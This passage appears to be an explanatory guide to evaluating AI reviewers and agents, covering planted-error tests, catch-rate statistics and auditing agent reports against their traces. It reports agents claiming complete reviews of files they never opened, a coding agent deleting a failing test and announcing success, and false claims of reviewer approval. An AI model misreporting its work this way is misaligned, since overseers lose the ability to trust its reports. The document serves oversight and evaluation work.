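Fang and colleagues later measured detection directly by counting how often reviews of 115 of the flawed papers listed the inserted error among the weaknesses. ProReviewer caught 27% of the errors. AI-Scientist-v2, an existing system running on a model about fifty times larger, caught 21%, and two systems trained on past reviews caught 2% and 5%. These results are compatible with the earlier ones, since a reviewer that mentions one error in four or five may barely change its average tone or score. The figures do not show how often each system reported errors that were not there.

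ProReviewer works through a paper section by section and keeps a log of its claims, marking each as supported, weak, invalid or still to be verified. Every strength and weakness in the final review must cite entries in the log. When two people audited 120 of its review points, the cited entries supported 98% of them, but only 87% of the entries were faithful to the paper. Misread tables were one of the two main causes of errors in the entries.

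The log also showed that ProReviewer had sometimes found the inserted error and written it down, then left it out of the review. Anyone who read only the review would conclude that ProReviewer had missed the error. A compliance agent could do the same with the twelve-month limit. Its reporting would then need fixing, because its reading would be sound.

### The August 2026 audit

In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) varied both the content and the irrelevant details in one experiment. Two models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, reviewed 165 papers from a 2026 machine-learning conference. The papers were submitted after both models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised them.

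Each paper appeared with its authors hidden, with prestigious affiliations, or with invented, obscure ones, and with or without its figures. Alharbi also inserted 145 errors into 55 of the papers. Each error contradicted something still in the text or a figure, so that a careful reader could find it. The models reviewed the flawed papers once with an ordinary prompt and once with an added instruction to cross-check numbers, claims and figures. In all, the experiment produced 9,900 reviews.

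The models' scores hardly reflected the papers' quality. Human reviewers had given the clear rejections an average of 3.4 out of 10 and the clear acceptances 6.8. Both models gave every group of papers an average between 7.0 and 7.2 when they worked from the text alone. Adding the figures raised the highest group average to 8.1.

With the ordinary prompt, the models caught 12.1% of the errors. The one-sentence instruction to cross-check raised this to 22.2%, but the models still missed more than three-quarters of the errors. With the ordinary prompt, neither model caught any reversed statements, such as an edit that changed "accuracy improves with depth" to "accuracy degrades with depth" while the tables still showed the improvement. This was true with or without figures. Overall, the models were less likely to catch errors when they had the figures.

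Author identity made no detectable difference. Qwen's average score was 7.43 with the authors hidden, 7.44 with prestigious affiliations and 7.38 with obscure ones, and the catch rates did not differ significantly. This is only limited reassurance, because Qwen gave rejected and accepted papers almost the same scores, which left little room for prestige to affect them.

Half of the reviews that models wrote without seeing the figures described figures anyway, although the form told the models to write "not assessable". Adding an AI editor did not help. It read each pair of reviews along with the paper, and its accept-or-reject decisions matched the conference's 60.6% of the time, the same rate as a rule that accepted every paper with an average review score of at least 6.

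### Whether odd texts explain the results

All these tests use altered material, and an alteration may affect the verdict for the wrong reason. A clumsy edit could alert a reviewer to an error it would miss in a real leaflet. An implausible source could lead a careful reviewer to trust its own knowledge instead, and the test would wrongly count that as a failure to read the source.

Abbas and colleagues found clear signs of the second problem. About a quarter of the answers from their largest Qwen model included the false date from the passage, the date from the model's memory, and an objection that the source looked wrong. Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory 4.6% of the time when the false date was two to five years off, and 16.3% of the time when it was more than a century off. In an early version of the experiment, they changed the passages but not their titles, which roughly doubled the rate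 of answers from memory.

Oddness is a less convincing explanation for what Dycke and Gurevych found, because odd edits should have made the reviews more critical, and the reviews did not change. Two more plausible explanations are that the edits did little damage or that the measures were too insensitive to detect a response. Human readers judged that 90% of a sample of the edits undermined the paper's soundness and 91% were plausible. To test the measures, Dycke and Gurevych built an artificial reviewer that took existing reviews, added one comment about the inserted flaw and lowered the score. All three measures detected the difference. The surface edits are a weaker control. They show how much reviews vary when the text changes at all, but a spelling change cannot reproduce whatever might be odd about a false claim.

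It is better to test a reviewer without writing a false text. Shah and colleagues showed models the same answer about an old standard and changed only the date in the question. The answer was wrong for a date after the standard was replaced and right for a date before, so its wording couldn't reveal the error. In a pilot, one open model objected to almost every old standard whatever the date. If it had been tested only on the later date, it would have had an excellent catch rate.

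The leaflet's matched pair has the same advantage, because each sentence is true with one source and false with the other. The altered source could still look odd, since few banks promise an introductory rate that never ends, so someone who knows savings products should read it before the test. The bank must also change the twelve-month limit in each of the 40 sources that mentions it, or the agent may find the real limit in another document and fail version B for a good reason.

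## Measuring a review by planting known errors

A matched pair shows whether one particular error changes a review's verdict. Measuring what share of errors the review catches requires knowing how many there were, and the simplest way to know that is to plant the errors.

In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025), researchers had a language model check a table of facts that people had extracted from ten documents, then planted errors in the table and had the model check it again. The model accepted nine of ten wrong publication dates. It also accepted all 40 cells whose contents the researchers had swapped with those of another row or column, and cited page numbers as support. Without the planted errors, those page numbers would have looked like evidence of careful checking.

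### The procedure

The bank's marketing manager could test her compliance agent in eight steps.

1. List the types of error that would do harm, such as wrong figures, missing conditions, statements that no source supports and statements that contradict each other.
2. Grade the planned errors by severity. A rate of 4.1% in place of 4% is subtle, and a rate of 14% is blatant.
3. Plant a few errors in copies of several leaflets. Record the location, type, severity, original wording, new wording and correct answer for each one.
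4. Ask a second person to confirm that each planted error really is an error.
5. Keep an unaltered copy of every leaflet.
6. Run the usual review on all the copies, with the usual instructions and in mixed order.
7. Match the review's findings to the planted errors.
8. Work out the catch rate (planted errors reported, divided by planted errors) and the false-alarm rate (sound statements wrongly reported, divided by sound statements).

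Step 4 is easy to skip. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) audited 40 of the errors it had planted in research papers and judged that 33 were valid, two were not errors and five were ambiguous. A perfect reviewer that reported only the 33 valid errors would have scored 82.5% on those 40.

The manager should count a planted error as caught only when a finding names the fault. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) planted five errors in each document and used a points system to match findings to them. A finding needed two points to match an error, and it got three for being on the same line, whatever it said. Under this rule, a complaint about the grammar of the sentence with the wrong rate would count as catching the wrong rate. If the manager has the agent's trace, she should search it as well as the review, because Fang and colleagues found errors that their reviewer had noted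 in its log but left out of its review.

The test includes unaltered copies because a reviewer that objects to everything will catch every planted error. *CompliBench* (2026) tested how well language models find breaches of guidelines in conversations, a task close to the bank's. The models objected too often to compliant passages and also missed real breaches, mainly because they misjudged which situations a guideline covers.

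An unaltered copy can still contain errors. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used a GPT-5-based checker on 2,500 published AI papers, and it reported at least one mistake in 99.2% of them. People examined 316 of the reported mistakes and confirmed 263. Someone therefore has to judge each finding on an unaltered copy before calling it a false alarm. *When Does a Second Model Help?* counts every finding that matches no planted error as false, which makes its reviewers look worse than they are.

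Suppose the bank tests the agent on five leaflets with 60 statements each and plants four errors in each leaflet. The agent catches 14 of the 20 planted errors and also finds seven real ones. On the unaltered copies it reports 16 statements. A compliance officer confirms the same seven real errors and rejects the other nine reports. If about 290 of the 300 statements are sound, the false-alarm rate is 9/290, or 3%, but 56% of the reports (nine of 16) are wrong. Many studies call the second figure the false-positive rate. That figure shows how much staff time the agent will waste, and it depends heavily on how many real errors the leaflets contain.

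### Estimating how many errors remain

The method comes from software engineering. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report for the US Air Force, credits it to Harlan Mills, who suggested putting known errors into a program before giving it to someone to debug. Biologists use a similar method to count fish: they catch, tag and release some, then estimate the population from the share of tagged fish in the next catch.

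For errors, the estimate is:

total errors = all errors found × errors planted / planted errors found

The bank's agent found 21 errors, including 14 of the 20 that were planted. Since it caught 70% of the planted errors, the seven real errors it found are probably about 70% of the real ones. That implies about 10 real errors in total, so about three remain.

The formula fails if the review finds no planted errors, because it then divides by zero. The Air Force report also gives a version that adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result. For the bank, this version gives 9.8 real errors instead of 10.

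Both versions assume that a reviewer is equally likely to find any error, planted or real. The report concedes that this "may not reflect the facts of life in computerland". Some errors are obvious to everyone, while others are hard for any reviewer to find. If the planted errors are all obvious, the estimate covers only the obvious real errors.

The same arithmetic works on published results. Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 errors in copies of five papers that members of their team had co-written, and their checker caught 60% of them. It reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per published paper. If 83% of those reports were right, it found about 3.9 real mistakes per paper, which at a 60% catch rate implies that the average paper contained about 6.5. This estimate is rough because people confirmed reports only for papers in which the checker had found something potentially serious.

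### How much 14 out of 20 can show

An agent that catches 14 of 20 errors has a measured catch rate of 70%, but an agent with a true rate of 55% or 80% could easily produce the same result. The Wilson interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, gives a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. If *p* is the share caught and *n* the number planted, it runs between the two values of:

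(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, *z* is 1.96. With 14 of 20 errors caught, the expression comes to (0.796 ± 0.223) / 1.192, so the interval runs from about 48% to 85%. The simpler formula in many textbooks, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable for small samples. If the agent caught all 20 errors, that formula would give an interval of zero width at 100%, while the Wilson interval would run from 84% to 100%.

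| Errors planted | Errors caught | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 40–89% |
| 20 | 14 | 48–85% |
| 100 | 70 | 60–78% |
| 400 | 280 | 65–74% |

Twenty errors are enough to expose a reviewer that catches almost nothing, but too few to tell a good reviewer from a mediocre one or to show that a new prompt has raised the catch rate from 70% to 80%. Results for each type of error are even less precise. If the bank plants five errors of each type and the agent catches four of the five wrong figures, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate on wrong figures runs from 38% to 96%. The bank would do better to repeat the test every month and pool the results, as long as the agent and its instructions stay the same.

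The uncertainty in the catch rate carries over to the number of errors that remain. A catch rate of 85% implies about eight real errors in total, and a rate of 48% implies about 15, so between one and eight may still be in the leaflets. The true uncertainty is wider, because the number of real errors the agent found also depends on luck.

### A benchmark with 357 planted errors

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, carried out the procedure on a larger scale. They used 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning papers, all posted online after the tested models' training cutoffs. They kept a clean copy of each paper and made three altered copies. Each altered copy had four errors, one each in the categories of citations, numbers, mathematics and general issues. Across the three copies, each category had one subtle, one clear and one blatant error. One paper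 had too few equations for the mathematical errors, which left 357 errors in all.

The citation errors changed what a paper said about a source but not the reference itself. A subtle one replaced the source's figure of 14.3% with 16.5%, and a blatant one turned an upper limit on the energy of cosmic rays into a lower limit. The general issues ranged from typos to an abstract that contradicted the rest of the paper.

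Twelve reviewers took part. Six were single models: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each run with a short prompt and a long one. The short prompt was one sentence asking for a referee's report, and the long one gave almost 6,000 words of instructions. Two more were Claude Code, an agent that can run programs and fetch papers, using Opus 4.7 with each of the same prompts. Three were publicly available reviewers. The last was Skepthical, which Zubeldia and colleagues built themselves. It has separate agents for each category that run calculations in code and read the cited papers.

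The table gives the percentage of planted errors that each reviewer caught, with astrophysics first and machine learning second.

| Reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 47 / 53 | 80 / 91 | 74 / 78 | 82 / 84 | 71 / 77 |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 18 / 58 | 80 / 91 | 76 / 91 | 73 / 84 | 61 / 81 |
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 22 / 29 | 80 / 80 | 74 / 78 | 67 / 69 | 60 / 64 |
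| Claude Code, long prompt | 27 / 60 | 91 / 87 | 71 / 71 | 56 / 76 | 61 / 73 |
| Claude Code, short prompt | 9 / 16 | 42 / 42 | 19 / 24 | 44 / 56 | 29 / 34 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long prompt | 21 / 58 | 79 / 84 | 55 / 78 | 58 / 69 | 53 / 72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, short prompt | 9 / 13 | 56 / 56 | 33 / 40 | 49 / 67 | 37 / 44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long prompt | 11 / 27 | 58 / 58 | 45 / 62 | 36 / 58 | 37 / 51 |
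| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short prompt | 4 / 0 | 13 / 4 | 2 / 11 | 27 / 29 | 12 / 11 |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 9 / not run | 53 / not run | 50 / not run | 51 / not run | 41 / not run |
| PaperAudit-Bench detector | 0 / 0 | 7 / 4 | 2 / 2 | 0 / 4 | 2 / 3 |
| OpenReviewer-8B | 0 / 0 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 0 | 4 / 4 | 1 / 2 |

With the same short prompt, GPT-5.5 caught about five times as many errors as Gemini. The prompt mattered almost as much as the model. In Claude Code, the long prompt more than doubled the catch rate in both fields, possibly because it led the agent to check the papers by running code. In astrophysics, the agent wrote and ran 21 multi-line programs with the long prompt, but with the short prompt it wrote none and only read each paper and replied, although it had the same tools. A bank that rents "a reviewer on model X" therefore knows little about the reviewer's catch rate until it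 has tested the model, prompt and tools together.

Skepthical's lead in astrophysics depends on the prompt GPT-5.5 receives. With a third prompt, which included 471 words on which kinds of error to look for, GPT-5.5 caught 69% of the planted errors in astrophysics and 76% in machine learning. Neither rate differed significantly from Skepthical's. Most of the rates for a single category also have margins of error of 10 to 18 percentage points either way.

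The next table shows the average catch rate by severity, leaving out the two reviewers that caught almost nothing.

| Category | Field | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | Astrophysics | 9% | 13% | 24% |
| Citations | Machine learning | 22% | 31% | 52% |
| Numbers | Astrophysics | 54% | 59% | 72% |
| Numbers | Machine learning | 57% | 70% | 71% |
| Mathematics | Astrophysics | 47% | 40% | 59% |
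| Mathematics | Machine learning | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| General | Astrophysics | 54% | 41% | 69% |
| General | Machine learning | 71% | 45% | 81% |

More severe errors were not always easier to catch. Among the general issues, reviewers caught more subtle errors than clear ones because the subtle ones were slips such as typos, which are easier to spot than a mismatch between a paper's methods and its results. In astrophysics, reviewers missed three-quarters of the blatant citation errors, including reversals of a source's conclusion.

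On the clean copies, reports of errors were mostly sound. In astrophysics, less than 9% of each system's reports were clearly false, except for the two weakest reviewers. In machine learning, the three single models with the long prompt had higher rates, of 12–23%. Reports of mathematical errors were the least reliable. Among the stronger systems, 30% of these reports were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of reports about general issues.

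Because these figures are shares of reports, they can move in a misleading direction, so the manager should also look at the counts. In machine learning, switching GPT-5.5 to the long prompt cut its false reports from 12 to 9, but its total reports fell from 131 to 69, so the share that was false rose from 9% to 13%.

Language models also did most of the marking. Three models from different companies voted on whether each review had found each planted error, and they nearly always agreed. One researcher judged 132 of these cases without seeing the models' votes and agreed with them on 127. In the other five, the models credited a catch that the researcher rejected, so the published catch rates may be slightly high. The models agreed much less often on whether an error reported in a clean paper was a false alarm, since there was no record of planted errors to compare it with. The bank can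 probably automate the check for planted errors, but a person should judge possible false alarms.

### Why reading the sources helped in only one field

The citation result is the most useful one for the bank. In astrophysics, Skepthical caught 47% of the citation errors, and no other system caught more than 27%. Claude Code could have fetched the cited papers, but its logs show that it never did. Skepthical downloads the cited paper as a fixed step and gives it to a model with instructions to judge the statement from that paper alone.

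Skepthical's advantage disappeared in machine learning, where it caught 53% of the planted errors. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus caught 58% with the long prompt, even though they could not open any of the cited papers.

Zubeldia and colleagues give two reasons why the models caught more citation errors in machine learning than in astrophysics. With the long prompt, the three single models caught 47% in machine learning and 17% in astrophysics. First, more of the machine-learning errors were detectable from general knowledge, such as a statement that credits a famous method to the wrong paper. Claude sorted the errors and put 14 of the 45 machine-learning errors in this group, against four of the 45 in astrophysics. Second, the models seem to know the machine-learning literature better. If the machine-learning errors had been the same mix as in astrophysics, the models would still have caught about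 40% of them, so the mix explains only about a quarter of the difference. The models did better on machine learning in every group, including the errors that should have required the cited paper to detect. The split is approximate because Claude sorted the errors in a single pass.

A leaflet for a new account is closer to the astrophysics papers. A model may have learned how deposit protection works, but it can't have learned the rate on an account that the bank launched this month. Testing the agent on leaflets for well-known products could easily mislead the manager, because the agent would rely heavily on memory.

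Even with enforced reading, Skepthical missed about half of the citation errors, mainly because its citation agents never selected the affected statements for checking. The agents choose up to ten important statements, depending on the paper's length, and then up to three more that look suspicious. The bank's orchestrator could avoid this by sending the reviewer all 60 statements, each with its source.

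### A hundred errors and a failed first version

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The errors in his first version were so basic that the models found them too easily for the test to be useful. He made the test harder over several rounds, largely by deleting text instead of altering it. In one paper he deleted a statistical step that the method required, and in another he deleted the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

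On the final version, the best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which were omissions. For example, Litvak had deleted one paper's statements that its authors had registered their plans in advance and had reported everything they measured, two things a careful reader would have asked about.

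Making the test harder was sensible, because a test that every reviewer passes can't rank them. But the 71% partly reflects how difficult Litvak chose to make the errors, so it would be wrong to use it in Mills's formula to estimate how many real errors a review misses. The test is better evidence of what kinds of error the systems miss. It also doesn't measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments in the run that caught 71 errors, and nobody checked whether the other comments were right.

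Other results confirm that omissions are hard to catch. In *Critical or Compliant?*, six models looked for flaws in chains of reasoning about images. Depending on the model, they detected 70–94% of contradictions but only 30–68% of omissions.

Omissions are also hard to plant. A document may still be acceptable without the deleted sentence, or may make the same point elsewhere, and there is no faulty line to match a finding against. Planting them is easier for the bank than for Litvak because the bank's 25 rules specify what a leaflet must contain. The bank can delete the sentence that gives the twelve-month limit on the 4% rate, confirm that the limit appears nowhere else in the leaflet, and record which rule requires it. Without the sources, the compliance agent has no good way to catch this error.

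### Whether planted errors resemble natural ones

Mills's estimate works only if reviewers find planted and natural errors about equally often. Knight and Ammann (1985) tested this for software in *An Experimental Evaluation of Simple Methods for Seeding Program Errors*. According to a summary of the experiment, *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique*, they planted single errors in 17 programs that did the same job, producing 408 faulty versions, and measured how long each version ran before it failed. Both the planted and the natural errors ranged from easy to very hard to find, so the two groups were roughly comparable. However, individual errors of the same type differed widely, and a planted error occasionally corrected a natural one.

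The evidence on AI reviewers is less encouraging. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, planted 1,164 contradictions in copies of 257 AI papers. They first had a model map how each paper's claims and evidence depended on one another, so they could grade each contradiction by its distance from a main claim. Their own review system, built on Claude Sonnet 4, caught over 70% of the contradictions that affected a main claim. In papers withdrawn because of real errors, it caught 26% of those errors when a related criticism counted, and 16% when the criticism had to match the withdrawal notice exactly.

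Several things besides planting may have widened this gap. Most of the withdrawn papers were in mathematics and physics, while the system was designed for machine learning. The 70% covers only the gravest planted errors, and the system caught fewer of the others. Some withdrawal notices were also vague. One gave only "a flaw in Lemma 9" as the reason, and the strict count gave no credit for a review that questioned whether Lemma 9 was correct. Withdrawn papers may also contain errors that are harder to find than most, since their authors missed them before posting. Still, every system Teo and colleagues tested did worse on the real errors, and the wording of the planted ones may have made them easier to notice. People who rated 50 of the planted errors judged that 34% did not fit smoothly with the surrounding sentences.

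A gap of this size would make the bank's estimate far too low. If its agent catches 70% of planted errors but only 26% of real ones, the seven real errors it found imply about 27 in total, so about 20 would remain in the leaflets instead of three. The bank can reduce the problem by basing its planted errors on mistakes that staff and customers have found in past leaflets, but it should still treat the estimate of remaining errors as a minimum.

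### Recognised tests and leftover errors

A reviewer could also do well on the test by recognising it. Teo and colleagues point out that a system with internet access could find the original paper and compare it with the altered one. The compliance agent could do the same if it can open earlier drafts of the leaflet. The bank should therefore use leaflets it has not published, keep the originals where the agent can't reach them, and plant new errors each time. Litvak published his errors so that others could copy the method, and accepted that they would no longer work as a test.

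An unusual number of errors could also give the test away, or one glaring error could distract a reviewer from a subtle one. Zubeldia and colleagues checked for distraction and found that reviewers caught errors at about the same rate whether the worst other error in the copy was blatant (45%) or subtle (47%). Every altered copy had four errors, so the researchers could not tell whether reviewers would have behaved differently with only one.

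The last risk is that a planted error reaches customers. Cameron (2013), in *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, gives an example in which testers find 73 of 100 planted faults and 219 real ones. By Mills's estimate, 81 real faults remain, and the 27 planted faults the testers missed bring the total to 108. If the bank released its test copies after correcting only what the agent found, they would contain about nine errors, six of the bank's own and three planted.

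A planted error could easily get printed in a chain, since the orchestrator may send an approved leaflet straight to the printer. The bank should disconnect that step during a test and plant errors only in copies. Before publishing a leaflet, the bank can use a simple program to compare the file with the unaltered original and search it for every altered wording in the record of planted errors.

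## Comparing what an agent says it checked with what it did

An auditor can check whether an agent did the work it reported on a particular leaflet by comparing the agent's report with its trace. If the report describes work that the trace shows the agent did not do, it is an overclaim, even if the leaflet turns out to be correct. Planted errors can't show whether the agent did the work on that leaflet, because they measure how often a review catches faults across many documents.

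### Matching claims to tool calls

The auditor lists every piece of work the agent claims in its report, decides what record each would have left in the trace if it had been done, and looks for that record. She then marks each claim as supported, contradicted or unrecorded.

Suppose the bank's research agent ends its notes with "I reviewed all 40 sources, confirmed the rate in the current rate table, and found no newer deposit-protection rules."

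| Claim | Record that would show it | What the trace contains | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 sources reviewed | Text from each of the 40 sources in a tool result | Text from 31 sources | Contradicted |
| Rate confirmed in the current rate table | The table's row for this account | The row, which gives 4% | Supported |
| No newer deposit-protection rules found | A search for newer rules, with its results | A call to an outside search service that keeps its own records | Unrecorded |

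A missing record contradicts a claim only if the trace is complete. If the bank's software logs every tool result and the trace contains no text from nine sources, the agent never opened them. If the software logs only some results, the agent may have read all 40 sources without the trace showing it. Missing and summarised traces require other methods.

The auditor also has to decide what "reviewed" means before she looks at the trace. The weakest reasonable meaning is that some of the source's text reached the agent, and she can determine from the trace whether it did.

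*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) gives a real example of a contradicted claim. A coding agent assigned to update a set of software tests deleted one that it had failed to convert, then announced that the tests were converted, with a tick beside the line. Other agents in the study falsely claimed that a review agent had approved their work. That kind of claim is easy to check in a chain, because a real approval would also appear in the reviewer's own trace.

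### Computing coverage

The research agent opened 31 of the 40 sources, so its coverage by number of sources is 78%. Coverage can be much lower when measured in a finer unit, such as lines. If the nine unopened sources contain 6,000 of the 10,000 lines, the agent read at most 40% of the text. It may also have opened the account's terms but received only the first page, missing the twelve-month limit on the fourth.

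Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured reading at three levels:

- An agent *touched* a file if at least one line found in no other file appeared in a tool result. A file name or a command was not enough, and neither was wording that several files shared.
- The share of *lines read* was the share of all such unique lines that appeared in tool results.
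- An agent read the evidence for a planted error only if every line needed to recognise the error had appeared.

The first measure is deliberately lenient, since reading one line counts as touching a file, however long the file is. An agent that fails this measure has not read any of the file.

### OverclaimBench

Smyth and colleagues used these measures in OverclaimBench, a set of five tasks in which an agent must review many files and write a one-page brief.

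| Task | Files | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|
| Audit the security of a billing service | 100 | 4, such as stored card numbers |
| Review the configuration of a company's cloud systems | 100 | 1, a fraud alarm with its response switched off |
| Decide whether a payments service is ready for release | 221 | 4, such as a permission check that covers only the first account in a batch |
| Vet a collection of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 incorrect steps |
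| Plan a software team's next period of work from its backlog | 519 | 3, such as a backup job that reports success while failing |

They ran twelve models 20 times on each task. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks that involved code, which left 1,140 runs. Eight proprietary models ran in their makers' own coding tools, and four models with downloadable weights ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each proprietary model could take in all of a task's files at once, so those models did not skip files for lack of room. The prompts did not pressure the agents to cheat, and asked them to report how they had scoped the review.

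Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs, or 67.9%. The language model Claude Opus 4.8 compared the agent's report from each of these runs with the list of untouched files. It judged that the agent admitted the omission in 152 reports, did not mention it in 213, and claimed a complete review in 409. Smyth and colleagues call the last two groups, which make up 80.4% of the incomplete reviews, misleading.

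| Model | Touched every file | Admitted the gap | Did not mention it | Claimed a complete review | Misleading share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 82% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 95% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 67% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59% |
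| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 83% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 90% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (40 runs) | 0 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 85% |

Some of the false claims were extreme. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 touched one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all 240 in full. In another, Claude Opus 5 touched 175 of 221 files, then wrote that it had read all 221 and that this was "not a sample". It missed one planted defect, which was in a file it had never opened.

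The omissions are harder to spot. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which was true, but it had not opened 85 of them. An auditor who checks claims one by one would mark that claim as supported. She also has to compare the list of files with the trace to find files that the agent neither opened nor claimed to have opened.

Smyth and colleagues collected eight verdicts from the judge for each run, and all eight agreed for 91% of the incomplete runs. Most of the disagreements were about whether a report had claimed a complete review or only omitted the gap, and both count as misleading. Agreement doesn't establish accuracy, since a judge can make the same mistake eight times, but the paper prints 17 example runs beside what the agents reported, so readers can compare the two.

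The rates should not be applied to other work. Smyth and colleagues tested only five tasks, which they developed mainly by trying them on Claude Opus. Smaller sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour, so they chose larger ones with evidence spread across files. But the bank's research agent has a similar job, with many documents to read and a short report to write, and nothing in the study's prompts provoked the false claims.

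### Why opening a file isn't enough

The next table compares how often agents failed to report the planted defects, by how they described their coverage.

| Type of run | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Touched every file | 342 of 1,055 (32%) |
| Did not mention the gap | 273 of 650 (42%) |
| Claimed a complete review | 720 of 1,237 (58%) |
| Admitted the gap | 367 of 478 (77%) |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap did worst, partly because many of them were working on the proofs, where defects were hardest to see, but their readers knew that some files remained unread. The mix of tasks could also distort the 1.8 figure, so it does not isolate the effect of overclaiming.

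Reading is more clearly linked to catching defects. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when all the evidence for it had reached them, and 1.8% of the time when it had not. Reading the evidence is therefore nearly indispensable, but agents that had read all of it still failed to report about one defect in six.

In 17.8% of the runs where agents touched every file, they still read less than half of the lines.

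The proofs show how an agent can read an error and still approve it. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single file with a faulty step and asked for the usual sign-off. When the model approved the proof, its report restated the faulty step in its correct form without noting the change. The report also stated that every step was justified, although the faulty step was the only one in the file with no justification. The model may have recalled the standard argument instead of checking the one in the file, just as an agent might approve a deposit-protection limit from memory. It may also have noticed the fault but failed to include it in the report.

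### Dividing the reading among subagents

An obvious remedy for skipped files is to give each subagent fewer files. Smyth and colleagues tested this with three Claude and three GPT models in another 1,200 runs. The prompt required the agent to use subagents in half of the runs and forbade them in the other half.

| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
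| Average share of lines read | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |

Smyth and colleagues stress the last row and conclude that subagents improve coverage but not honesty. The table also supports a more favourable reading, since multiplying the last two rows gives 276 misleading reports without subagents and 183 with them, a fall of about a third. By that count, a bank would be better off with subagents. But it should trust an unqualified report no more than before, because agents that used subagents and still left a gap almost never disclosed it.

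A lead agent may not know what its subagents skipped. Smyth and colleagues note Anthropic's warning that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". Instead of relying on such claims, the bank's orchestrator could calculate coverage from the subagents' traces and attach the figure to the report.

### Two explanations for overclaiming

Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways training could produce this behaviour. Developers train agents partly by having a person or program grade the agents' attempts and reinforcing the ones that score well.

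In the first explanation, called specification gaming, the grader sees a convincing report and can't tell whether the agent did the work. An agent that admits a gap may then score lower than one that claims to have finished, so training rewards the false claim. OpenAI similarly blamed false claims by its earlier model o3 on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful.

The second explanation is goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it elsewhere. If the training tasks were short enough that agents always did what they reported, training would not have distinguished the goal of doing the work from the goal of reporting it as done. The difference would appear only when a user assigned a longer task, such as one with 519 documents.

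The remedy depends on which explanation is right. Under the first, a grader that checks the trace would remove the reward for false claims. Under the second, that grader would have nothing to correct until the training included tasks long enough that an agent might skip work. The experiments do not test either explanation, and both may be partly right.

OpenAI has tried to fix this by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, which came out later, still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Models that learn to admit failure on impossible tasks may not learn to admit it on tedious ones. A vendor's assurance that it has trained its model to be honest about failure is a poor substitute for checking the trace.

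### Ten fixes marked "PASS"

When an agent reports that it changed something, an auditor can inspect what was changed. Lei and Lei (2026), in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, did this on AITRAP, a platform they run where AI agents work on shared problems. A coordinating account announces repairs to the platform's code and marks them "PASS". From 179 announcements, Lei and Lei extracted ten claims that a specific repair was in a specific file.

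Eight of the ten claims gave enough detail to look up the repair, but only six of the repairs were in the named file. Lei and Lei concluded that 40% of the claims had failed verification.

Lei and Lei's breakdown of the four failures supports a milder conclusion, because none of them is clearly a missing repair. Two repairs were in a different file from the one named. A third was in a file with the right name, but in a folder the search did not cover. Lei and Lei could not reproduce the fourth failure, because the code they had been looking for was there after all. The announcements were unreliable about where the repairs were, which matters to anyone maintaining the code, but it would be wrong to mark at least two of them "contradicted".

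Another test required the file to have been last modified at or after the announcement, and three claims failed it. But anyone who makes a repair and then announces it will fail this test, unless somebody edits the file again later.

It is also unclear how much the case reveals about AI agents. The paper calls the coordinating account an agent, but its disclosure of roles lists the human author as that account's operator and describes two other accounts as based on language models. The case is more useful as a warning to auditors that "not found" may mean the search was too narrow. An auditor should record where she looked and try the check on a claim she knows to be true.

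### Linking claims to evidence

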